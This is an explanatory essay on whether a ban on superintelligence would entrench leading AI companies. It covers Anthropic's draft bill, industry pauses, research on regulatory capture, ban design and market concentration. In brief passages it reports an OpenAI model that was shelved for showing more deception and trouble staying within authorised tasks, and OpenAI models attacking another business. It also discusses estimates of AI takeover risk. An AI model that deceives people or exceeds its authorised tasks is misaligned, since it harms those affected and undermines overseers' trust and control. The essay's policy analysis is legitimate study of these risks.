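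The court would have owed no deference to the department or to the evaluators. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would also have had to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode noted that the bill didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. The bill would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI and stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

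This bill is poor evidence of a plan to keep rivals out through regulation, because a company with that aim would ask for a powerful regulator and the bill would have created a very weak one. The bill's rules for evaluators also fit badly with Sacks's complaint about cost. Evaluators could certify themselves, and laboratories could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. Such audits would be bad for safety, but start-ups could afford them more easily.

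The bill fits what AI Now means by capture much better, because it would weaken the rules that bind Anthropic itself. Hashim thinks Anthropic was mainly protecting itself from the government, which had forced it to withdraw its two best models in June, and Mowshowitz came to a similar view. In this view, the company feared that officials would use a blocking power against Anthropic alone. That motive is self-interested but has little to do with start-ups.

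Anthropic at first defended the draft, which a spokesperson said contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, then promised to rewrite the part on state laws. He said the draft left out pacing because the idea was so new that the company was still working out how to put it into law. Mowshowitz, who quotes Cimino's statement in full in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), replied that a company's opening offer to Congress shows what it is prepared to settle for.

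Amodei's November essay is stricter on several of these points. He writes that the government should be able to block models through an administrative process, that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states may exceed, and that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from being sued. The last point directly answers Erickson, who had complained in September that Amodei proposed audits, which cost a large company relatively little, and ignored liability, which grows with the harm a product does. But Anthropic has drafted only the October version as a bill, and an essay commits the company to much less than a bill does.

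### Slowing down without a law

On the night of Amodei's first essay, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, adding that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Both companies had already stopped some of their training that summer, and both did more to slow down afterwards.

OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer while it added monitoring. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and that The Wall Street Journal's sources described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

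These decisions slowed OpenAI down, but a company with no interest in pacing might have made them too. OpenAI's models had just attacked another business, and customers don't want an agent that deceives them. An OpenAI employee known as Roon, who signed the employees' letter, called the summer's pauses a success for pacing but added, "Next time let's do it proactively".

By its own account, Anthropic acted before an incident forced it to. Amodei wrote on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic also promised to try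 a 14-day version of the waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier, and had already begun working with evaluators inside the company.

How much this says about Anthropic's motives depends on what the delay cost. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that there is an even chance that the company is sincere, and that a sincere company would make such a delay 80% of the time. If the delay is cheap, an insincere company might make it 40% of the time for the publicity, and the observer should now put the chance of sincerity at 67%. If the delay is expensive, an insincere company might make it only 10% of the time, and the figure rises to 89%. (The percentages are invented.)

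Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also nearly half of the best open-weight model's three-month lag in early December. But Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the next model may arrive later and be somewhat better. Lifland's group estimates that the delay would put off dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate. It expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to the wait as AI took over more of the research.

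EconoTimes reported that the investment firm Wedbush saw no material near-term effect from the pause on Anthropic's revenue or computing costs. A reader of the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its chips to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader answered that an employee would probably expose a sham pause. The evaluators inside Anthropic could settle the question if the company let them publish how it used its chips in November and December.

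Anthropic went public less than two weeks before it announced the delay, and Karpf had remarked that Amodei wasn't worried enough to put off the stock market listing. Altman did put off OpenAI's, saying in September that the company had too much safety work to do. But Karpf trusts Altman's sincerity less than Amodei's, so even he doesn't treat a delayed listing as proof of sincerity. Calling for a slowdown was also a risky way to prepare for a listing. Olson reports that global markets dipped on the Monday after Amodei's first essay, as investors considered what a slowdown would do to economic growth.

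A sincere company can also fail Sacks's test because it doesn't dare to stop alone, which is why the employees asked in their letter for tools that would let everyone slow down together. The companies may also have had a defensive motive. Berkowitz suggested in September that a public commitment to safety might be their only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, and Sanders had proposed his ban nine days before Amodei's essay. A company that asks for pacing to avoid a ban is protecting itself, but more from Congress than from start-ups.

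Passing the test would not show that the proposed rules are harmless, either. Baker said in September that Amodei was surely sincere, and that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term".

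## Could companies turn a ban to their advantage after it passes?

A ban that treats every company alike when it passes may favor some of them years later. Officials have to interpret it, grant exceptions and decide when it ends, and the companies it binds have more reason than anyone to influence those decisions. A ban could therefore entrench the incumbents even if they had opposed it.

### How campaigners could lose control of their own ban

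In a 2026 online discussion, a supporter of a global halt relayed, without fully sharing, the worry that companies could turn a ban to their advantage. Campaigners for a ban are gathering political support, but few of them are skilled politicians, and people who are may take over that support for other ends. The AI companies might set up a sham body for "industry self-regulation" and get it a seat on the panel that decides which research is allowed. The panel would reject everyone else's research, while the companies continued their own under an exception for safety research. This would shut out challengers without removing the danger that had justified the ban. The supporter cited the railroad commission of 1887 as a precedent, though historians dispute that account of it.

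The free-market think tank R Street, like Andreessen, casts AI safety advocates as "Baptists". But here the bootleggers would take over a law they had opposed, rather than one they had helped pass.

Other people in the discussion thought that even a captured ban would be better than none, because in an open race no company can stop even if it wants to. The supporter answered that a captured ban might make the companies more powerful or leave China alone in the lead, and that good rules would then be harder to get. Someone else objected that this argument counts against any attempt to regulate AI. It does, but companies could take over a panel that approves research much more easily than a rule that forbids the same thing to everyone. Organisers from PauseAI accepted that the danger was real, and wanted careful drafting and a demand clear enough that people would notice if someone altered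 it.

A captured ban would slow the race only if it slowed the companies that had captured it. In theory, a weak rule can also be worse than none. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* presents a mathematical model in which one company produces a general AI system and a specialist adapts it to a particular field. Weak safety rules aimed mainly at the specialist can lead to less investment in safety than no rules at all, presumably because the producer leaves the work to the specialist. Rules aimed properly at both can leave both better off. The model is about safety rules in general, but a captured ban could resemble the weak rules in the model if the incumbents kept their exceptions and the firms that adapt their models had to do the paperwork.

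### What researchers have found about capture

Researchers who have looked for capture in AI policy have mostly found companies trying to weaken rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), report 17 interviews with policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They count a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so a bad rule that legislators wrote without the industry's help wouldn't qualify.

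Most interviewees feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against their competitors, and two of them were sceptical. One said that AI companies weren't trying to build regulatory moats because they hadn't yet commercialised their products successfully. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. No interviewee thought the companies were trying to capture the institutions that would govern AI.

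The argument about commercial success is out of date, since the leading companies now sell billions of dollars' worth of AI a year. The finding about institutions is also weak evidence about a ban, because in early 2024 the United States had no AI regulator to capture. Wei and colleagues didn't choose their interviewees at random, and they approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They also warn that companies may behave differently once rules are in force.

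Their results on how companies exert influence are more useful here. Interviewees most often mentioned agenda-setting, or steering officials towards some questions and away from others, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in nine. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know far more than anyone else. A panel deciding whether an experiment counted as safety research would spend most of its time on such technical details.

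Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, from lobbying to disregarding existing laws, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles (*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, 2026). In 49 of the articles, they also found an argument that served to justify the companies' influence. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15 articles).

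Those are arguments for weaker rules, the opposite of a moat. A company that wanted a moat would more likely argue that AI is too dangerous for small firms to build, but no such argument is among the 11 recurring ones that Birhane and colleagues identified. The closest is that lawmakers misunderstand the technology and companies are better placed to uncover problems, which a company could use to ask for a seat on a panel.

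Birhane and colleagues measured what journalists reported. They didn't try to establish how much capture there was or whether it worked. Three quarters of the articles came from Reuters, in periods between October 2023 and March 2025, well before the Sanders-Casar bill. Labeling the articles also required a lot of judgment. Two researchers read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion.

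*AI safety and regulatory capture*, published in the journal AI & Society in August 2025, more directly addresses the fear that regulation would protect leading companies. According to its abstract, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki, powerful organisations can use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly, and AI safety has "enormous potential" for this. The paper describes the harms that captured safety rules would probably cause and criticises several proposed remedies. It gives reasons to expect capture but can't show how common it is.

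These findings can be reconciled. Before a ban passes, a company that dislikes it will try to weaken it for everyone. Once the ban is in place, the company can weaken it for itself by winning an exception, which gives it an advantage over rivals that must still follow the strict rule. So if companies are good at weakening rules, legislators have more reason to be careful with exceptions.

Challengers can lobby for exemptions too. Two of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. After co-founding the start-up Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

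The White House accord is the closest thing to the sham body in the campaigners' discussion. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

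The accord doesn't stop anyone else from doing research, so it doesn't protect the companies that signed it from competition, and nothing suggests that they signed it to prepare for such protection. But if Congress later passed a ban and needed someone to judge which research was safe, these companies would have standards and auditors ready. One expert told Wei and colleagues that large companies may welcome laws that require what they already do, because they avoid new costs while their competitors have to reach the same level.

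### Where a ban leaves room for discretion

A ban with no exceptions gives officials little to decide, so companies gain little by influencing them. Each exception makes a ban less harmful to useful work but gives companies something else to lobby for.

An exception for safety research in general would be much harder to police than the narrower ones in MIRI's draft treaty. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and a company knows far more about its own experiments than a regulator does. In its modelling, the group assumes that using 25% of a company's computing power for safety research would advance its models' capabilities as much as putting another 5% directly into capability work. On that assumption, an incumbent with a million chips that won an exception for 250,000 of them would gain as much as if it had 50,000 chips working on capabilities,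 while a start-up without an exception would gain nothing.

Officials also have to keep lowering any compute threshold in the ban's definitions, because developers need less computation each year to reach the same capability. Companies can lobby over each change. An expert at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that companies tried to raise the thresholds in the AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

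Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes basing the trigger on a developer's total yearly spending on AI research or computing power, which would be harder to manipulate. An accountant could check this spending without deciding what a model can do. This trigger would work for the duties that accompany a ban, such as inspections, but not for the ban itself, which has to cover a small developer who finds a cheap way to build superintelligence.

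If a ban has an expiry date, its supporters need a new majority for each renewal, and the leading companies could offer their support in return for an exception. A permanent ban avoids that bargaining, but if it turned out to protect those companies' lead, it would keep doing so until legislators repealed it.

The biggest decision is when to lift the ban. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, this would depend partly on broad agreement among scientists. Someone would have to decide when scientists agreed, and companies influence many of them. People interviewed by Wei and colleagues described companies paying for laboratories, endowing professorships and supplying the computing power that universities lack. Companies could support researchers who already agreed with them, without needing to change anyone's mind.

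### Who would be ahead when the ban ended?

A cap that lasted long enough would let a challenger catch up with the leader, but only in the models the cap allowed. When it ended, companies would resume work on more advanced models with whatever staff, chips and unreleased models they had kept.

Suppose Leader and Challenger both sell models that score 100, the highest score the ban allows. Before the ban, Leader also trained a model that scores 106, which it has kept in storage. Leader can release that model as soon as the ban ends. Challenger gains a point a month, so it needs six months to match it.

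Chips can have a similar effect. By Epoch AI's formula, five times as much training compute adds about 0.27 units of capability, or roughly six months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. A company that restarted with five times as many chips as its rival, and used them all for training, would therefore have a head start of about six months even if its methods were no better. If it had kept buying chips during the ban to serve its customers, and restarted with fifteen times as many as its rival, the head start would be about ten months.

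A company can also use the time during a ban to prepare. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might generate training data during a pause to use later. It describes computing power held back under an international agreement as "dry tinder", because it could lead to very fast progress once the agreement collapsed. The group is worried about safety, but the same chips would also affect which company led after the ban.

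The nearest precedent for lifting a restriction is airline deregulation, after which most of the new airlines failed or were sold. The comparison isn't very close, though, because the established airlines had been flying all along, while AI developers would be returning to work that had been illegal.

The order in which regulators let companies restart could matter as much as what the companies own. If an agency reviewed one developer at a time and spent three months on each, the fourth would restart nine months after the first. A common restart date would remove the first developer's advantage, but one slow review would then delay everyone.

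Incumbents would probably disagree about when to end the ban. A company with a strong unreleased model would want to restart soon, while one still catching up would prefer to wait. This disagreement makes the industry less likely to control the decision as a group, although a single well-connected company still might.

### Rules that are harder to capture

The design of a ban can reduce some of these problems, but legislators would have to write most of the protections into the law itself. A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the period before a draft exists may matter most, because it largely determines what the law will look like. Powerful companies can already be involved at that stage.

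#### Existing models and the level of the ceiling

Legislators could refuse to exempt existing models, so that incumbents could not keep selling products that nobody else was allowed to match. But every business that relied on a forbidden model would have to replace it, which would be a large burden on customers. Companies can switch off models on their own servers, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. Open-weight models above the limit would therefore stay in use and might win the incumbents' customers, which would help some challengers but reduce the ban's safety benefit.

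A tax on sales of exempted models would be milder. Congress did something similar when it taxed part of the CFC producers' windfall. But legislators would have to guess how much of a company's revenue came from the exemption, and if they guessed too high, the company might withdraw the model anyway.

A cap below today's frontier would bring the leaders down to a level that many developers could reach, but only if the leaders also had to withdraw their better models. If those models stayed on sale, a low cap would protect the leaders more than a high cap would. A low cap would also keep a larger amount of useful technology from the public and subject more small developers to inspection.

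Companies that withdrew their best models might keep copies to use after the ban ended. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors could watch a company delete a model and still not know whether it had another copy.

#### Permits sold at auction

Some caps would allow a limited number of large training runs, with a permit for each. A government could give the permits to companies that already train large models, much as the American government gave CFC producers allowances based on past output. If it auctioned the permits instead, those companies would have to pay for them, and the public would receive much of the windfall.

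An incumbent may be willing to pay more for a permit than a challenger would. Suppose a company would earn $900 million a year if it had the market to itself, and two competitors would earn $400 million each. One permit is for sale, and a newcomer needs it to enter the market. The newcomer will pay up to $400 million a year for it. The incumbent will pay up to $500 million a year to keep the newcomer out, because it would lose that much if the newcomer got in.

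A limit on how many permits one company may hold would prevent this, provided the regulator could tell who really owned each bidder. Auctions also raise a safety problem, because the permit goes to whoever pays most, and the richest developer may not be the most careful. Under a complete ban there would be no permits to sell.

#### Fixed limits instead of judgment

The AI Futures Project compares simple limits on computing power with a limit on risk. Under the risk limit, outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a company might have to stay below 1% a month. If the assessors put one company at 0.9% and another at 1.1%, only the second would have to change what it was doing, and nobody could prove that the assessors were biased.

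A company could also bribe an official to ignore a breach of a compute limit, but the AI Futures Project thinks this would be easier to catch, because the company either exceeded the limit or didn't. The LessWrong post *reverse regulatory capture* similarly argues that broad standards give regulators more discretion than fixed rules do and so leave more room for informal influence.

Still, the AI Futures Project considers a well-run risk limit the best option. Most of the delay from a fixed limit on the share of computing power used for development would come while models were still relatively weak. The group thinks the extra time would be more useful later, when models were more dangerous and could also help with safety research. Unlike a compute limit, a risk limit would also reward a company for choosing a safer design or removing a model that misbehaved.

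Enforcing fixed limits also takes some judgment. For example, a company that had to use most of its computing power for outside customers could pay one of those customers to generate training data and send it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, and auditors would have to check that they complied.

An impartial rule can also preserve an existing lead. The AI Futures Project describes one option that would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, a much longer wait than Amodei has suggested. Leader would use its own nine-month-old model. Challenger, four months behind, would have to use one about as good as Leader's best model from thirteen months ago, unless Leader rented it a better one.

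#### Evaluators and conflicts of interest

The White House accord allows companies to hire their own auditors, who then have a reason not to offend their clients. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for auditors and limits on the jobs that officials may take after leaving government. One of their interviewees expected companies to compete to hire whoever writes the first AI rules, because those people would have the contacts.

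Such limits would make it harder to recruit evaluators. On Karpf's figures, an evaluator who earned $80,000 a year and could earn $400,000 at Anthropic would give up $640,000 if the law barred the move for two years. A regulator could offer higher salaries, which would cost much less than a captured ban. Wei and colleagues also caution that governments need people who know the industry, and a strict rule could keep them away.

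The AI Futures Project would have several assessors estimate each company's risk and take a weighted average. That reduces the influence of any one assessor, but perhaps not enough. Suppose there are five assessors with equal weight, and four put a company's monthly risk at 1.2%. If the fifth is friendly to the company and says 0.1%, the average is 0.98% and the company passes a 1% limit. If the regulator used the middle estimate instead, the company would fail at 1.2%, and to pass, the company would have to win over three assessors instead of one. But the regulator would then also ignore a single assessor who had spotted a danger the others had missed.

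#### Liability instead of approval

Legislators could let companies develop AI without approval and make them pay for any harm they caused. Companies would have no approval panel to capture, and start-ups wouldn't have to wait for permission. Liability might favour small firms, because a company worth $40 million can't lose more than that, however much damage it does, while an incumbent could lose many billions.

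Liability works poorly for the largest risks because a small company has too little to lose. Legislators could make it buy insurance, but insurers would then decide who could afford to operate, and they might charge less to an incumbent with a long record. The AI Futures Project argues that judging safety after the event doesn't work when a single failure would be irreversible. A court can't compensate anyone for human extinction, so liability can't replace a ban meant to prevent it. Liability could still cover lesser harms from AI that a ban leaves legal.

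#### Sharing the permitted research

If some research has to stay legal, a government could make companies publish it. The AI Futures Project suggests this for research done with the computing power that companies would have to spend on safety. A company that used that computing power to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have little reason to disguise capability work as safety research. Regulators would mainly check that the company had published its results, so they wouldn't have to tell the two kinds of research apart.

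Companies might respond by keeping their best methods out of the safety experiments, which would make the experiments less informative about the models people use. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals how a model is built, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. That would restore some of the discretion that publication was supposed to remove.

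Publication would also help foreign developers, including any in countries that hadn't joined the ban. The group suggests starting with 5% of each company's computing power, a small enough share to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. It would raise the share to perhaps 25% once the arrangement was producing safety research without too much progress in capabilities.

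## If a ban did help the leaders, would that be a reason to reject it?

Even if a ban helped the leading companies, it could still be worth having. Their gain is a reason to reject the ban only if AI would be less concentrated without it. Anyone who thinks superintelligence might kill everyone would also accept a lot of concentration to prevent that.

### How concentrated would AI be anyway?

Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports a fear that a slowdown would consolidate the leaders' power just as many others are trying to catch up. This assumes that the others would otherwise succeed. Suppose a ban carried a 50% chance of leaving one or two companies in control of advanced AI. That sounds damning, but if the chance without a ban were 60%, the ban would make this outcome less likely. (Both figures are invented.)

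Economists have disagreed about where the market is heading. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards a natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two. This is because the models cost a great deal to train and very little to run for one more customer. If training a model costs $4 billion and serving every customer costs $1 billion, one company can supply the market for $5 billion. Two companies that split the customers would each have to train a model, so they would spend $9 billion in total.

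They wrote this when no other model matched GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra (2024) described fierce competition in *Concentrating Intelligence*. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra still thought that economies of scale might concentrate the market later.

The field has become more crowded since then. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and estimates that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and each typically held that position for only a few months. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) also finds a more crowded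 frontier, with usage spread more widely among developers. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic" and expects the risks to competition to grow, because a few companies control the chips, data and cloud services that developers need.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, think competition will last because, although only three or four companies can build the best model at any moment, others can match it about six months later for a fraction of the cost. Epoch AI's estimate that the computation needed falls sixfold each year implies a smaller saving. After six months, a follower would need about 40% as much computation, so training would cost $1.6 billion instead of $4 billion. To spend much less than that, the follower would also have to learn from the leader's outputs or settle for a slightly weaker model.

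Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a large user base gives a company a lasting advantage. Developers now improve models mostly by letting them practise tasks in virtual environments, which engineers can build without millions of customers. They even defend some market power, because the prospect of high profits encourages companies to invest in innovation. That defence would be weaker under a ban, since the protected companies couldn't spend their profits on building more capable models.

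Counting developers can make the market look more open than it is, because most of them earn little. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year in August 2026 and cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion for the whole generative AI market. Every other company that mainly develops models earned less than $1 billion a year at last count. China's six leading AI firms, some of which have other businesses, together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

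The market looks much less concentrated when measured by usage. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. No company had as much as a fifth of the traffic in July 2026, which gives a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of about 1,150. American authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. But OpenRouter's users are probably unusual, because Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of that traffic, while few of the American businesses in Ramp's data paid for such models.

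Revenue gives a different result. In a $200 billion market, Anthropic's $65 billion and OpenAI's $40 billion would add about 1,460 points to the index, and a third company with a fifth of the market would bring it to about 1,860. This estimate is rough, partly because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

#### Computing power and open models

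Amodei thinks AI concentrates power even without regulation. He says open-weight models help only a little, because they shift power to whoever has the most chips, which roughly means the frontier laboratories and perhaps the hardware makers. This is a convenient argument for the head of a frontier laboratory, though he also told an interviewer that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration, which he said had come about "almost by accident" (Fortune (2026)).

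Spending on data centres supports him. According to the OECD, the five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and forecasters expected $660 billion in 2026. Fortune reported that by October, four companies alone planned to spend up to $740 billion that year. But the leading AI developers don't yet control most of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half, though their share was growing.

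Control is tightest further up the supply chain. According to Akimitsu, the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A ban on superintelligence would not open those markets.

The coalition behind the open-weights letter of July 2026 argued that open models strengthen competition and help customers avoid dependence on one supplier. A revised version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Many may have hardly any users, but they show how easily outsiders can adapt an open model.

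Sacks also thought competition was working in August 2025, when he called the market "Goldilocks." Five major American companies were competing vigorously, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), though he warned that this could change.

A financial crash could also concentrate the industry. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those of the railroad era could let dominant companies absorb their rivals. Such a bust could happen without a ban, but a ban might also cause one if investors have been funding a product that becomes illegal.

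With so much disagreement, nobody can be confident that a ban would leave AI more concentrated than it would otherwise become. If Amodei is right, the leaders will gain power even without a ban, so there is less competition for a ban to destroy. If Goldstein and Salib are right, there is more competition to lose, but the fast followers they describe would need only about six months to reach a ceiling set at the leaders' level.

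### Higher prices and human lives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they call a "lethally dangerous technology". In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that governments should need a strong reason to ban a technology, but think superintelligence easily provides one. They don't discuss market shares there, but a ban's effect on them would hardly matter if superintelligence might kill everyone.

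A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a ban let AI companies charge 20% more and customers kept buying the same amount. In a $200 billion market, customers would pay an extra $40 billion a year, or $400 billion over ten years. If the ban also lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average, at a cost of $5,000 each.

The result holds even if extinction is very unlikely. In a debate with Max Tegmark, Dean Ball, who opposes a ban, put the chance that AI systems would take over and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01% (Shapira, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). If he is right about the probability, if such a takeover would kill everyone, and if a ban would remove the whole risk, then the ban would save 800,000 lives on average, at a cost of $500,000 each. American regulators often accept safety rules that cost several million dollars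 per life saved.

Higher prices alone are a poor reason to reject a ban that works. A stronger objection is that a ban could block the good that more advanced AI might do. Ball expects that by about 2030, AI systems will have largely solved mathematics and greatly sped up other sciences, without the dangers Tegmark fears. He worries that a law against superintelligence would forbid those systems too.

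### Concentrated control as a danger in itself

Many critics worry less about prices than about who would control AI. According to Kahn, Sacks wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons, but he objects to a few companies deciding who may work at the frontier and which research they may do. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) complains that people in the AI debate rarely question the instinct to centralize access for safety.

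Ball explains how a ban could produce that kind of control. The Statement on Superintelligence would allow development once scientists agreed that it was safe. Ball argues that somebody would have to build and test at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out. Only a specially approved group could do this legally, so the ban would create a monopoly, perhaps a "global governmental cartel". His worst fear is a tyranny in which a small group rules through its control of a tool of violence, a middle class lives off legal privileges and a large underclass has little power over their own lives. He thinks many kinds of regulation, including licensing, would make this substantially more likely.

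Ball's argument works best against a ban with an exception for research. Yudkowsky and Soares want treaties that would stop governments from building superintelligence too, so under their plan no approved group would have it. To avoid the monopoly Ball describes, their ban would also have to give up the experiments that might show how to build superintelligence safely. Sacks's slogan also fits licensing better than a complete ban, because a complete ban would leave no system to centralize or distribute.

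Tegmark answers differently, comparing AI with medicine, where a company may sell any drug it has shown to be safe enough. Several companies could pass such a test, so no single group would have a monopoly. But this is licensing, as Ball pointed out in the debate, and it favours companies that can afford the tests.

Without a ban, the race to superintelligence could also end in tyranny. Korinek and Vipra warn that if one company or a few controlled AI able to do any human mental work, their power would extend far beyond the economy. Ball shares some of this concern. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that an AI company worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us". He favours open-source models partly because they would spread power more widely, and he fears that early regulation could harm them.

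Some people want a ban for the same reason. In the debate, Tegmark said that Bernie Sanders and the conservative activist Steve Bannon were worried that superintelligence would leave American workers dependent on handouts. A ban might therefore raise or lower the risk of tyranny, depending on whether the approved laboratory or the winner of the race is more dangerous.

#### An illustrative comparison

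Suppose that a catastrophe in which humans lose control of AI would do 100 units of harm, that a lasting tyranny would do 50, and that a ban would halve the chance of the catastrophe. The table shows the ban's net benefit, in units of harm avoided, for different chances of catastrophe without a ban and different effects of the ban on the chance of tyranny. All the figures are illustrative, but the first and last rows use probabilities from the debate, although Ball and Tegmark described somewhat different outcomes. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90% if companies could release superintelligence without meeting any safety standards.

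| Chance of catastrophe without a ban | Ban lowers the chance of tyranny by 2 points | Ban raises it by 2 points | Ban raises it by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | +1.0 | −1.0 | −5.0 |
| 1% | +1.5 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| 5% | +3.5 | +1.5 | −2.5 |
| 20% | +11 | +9 | +5 |
| 90% | +46 | +44 | +40 |

If the ban raises the chance of tyranny by two percentage points, it is worth having once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 2%. If the increase is ten points, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed 10%. Entrenchment therefore makes almost no difference to someone who believes Tegmark's figure, but it is decisive for someone who believes Ball's and so expects the ban to prevent very little. The argument about entrenchment should matter most to people in between, who could reasonably change their minds after learning how a particular ban would work.

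The table assumes that the ban works and leaves out the benefits of the AI it would prevent. If those benefits were worth five units, a ban that raised the chance of tyranny by two points would be justified only if the risk of catastrophe were above 12%. In the debate, Tegmark said that Amodei had spoken of a risk of 15 to 25%. Amodei still opposes a ban, which makes sense if he thinks that it would fail, that the lost benefits would be very large, or that careful companies can lower the risk without it.

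Someone who decides that a ban is worth having even if it entrenches the leaders should still prefer an equally safe version that protects them less. Kahn's comparison with restaurants supports this. He thinks the public is better off with food safety rules even if they favour large chains. That advantage gives legislators a reason to make compliance easier for small restaurants, but not to weaken the safety standards.

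### When a proposer's self-interest counts as evidence

A company can profit from a proposal that is also right. DuPont stood to gain from the phase-out of CFCs, but this didn't affect whether CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which chemists could measure for themselves. Similarly, if Anthropic argues that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, critics can examine the argument without knowing what Anthropic would earn from a ban.

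Opponents of regulation have interests too. After Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) called the accusation convenient for people in the White House who want faster AI development and for some of Anthropic's competitors. Albergotti thought that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were sincere. Ball also has a financial interest. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI, which a ban would stop from building its most ambitious product. But he had already made his case against a ban in 2025, and anyone can check whether research on superintelligence would need an approved monopoly.

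Self-interest matters more when outsiders can't check a claim for themselves. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball says he is joining partly because frontier laboratories know so much that outsiders don't. That knowledge makes the laboratories valuable sources, but it also means few people can tell when they exaggerate.

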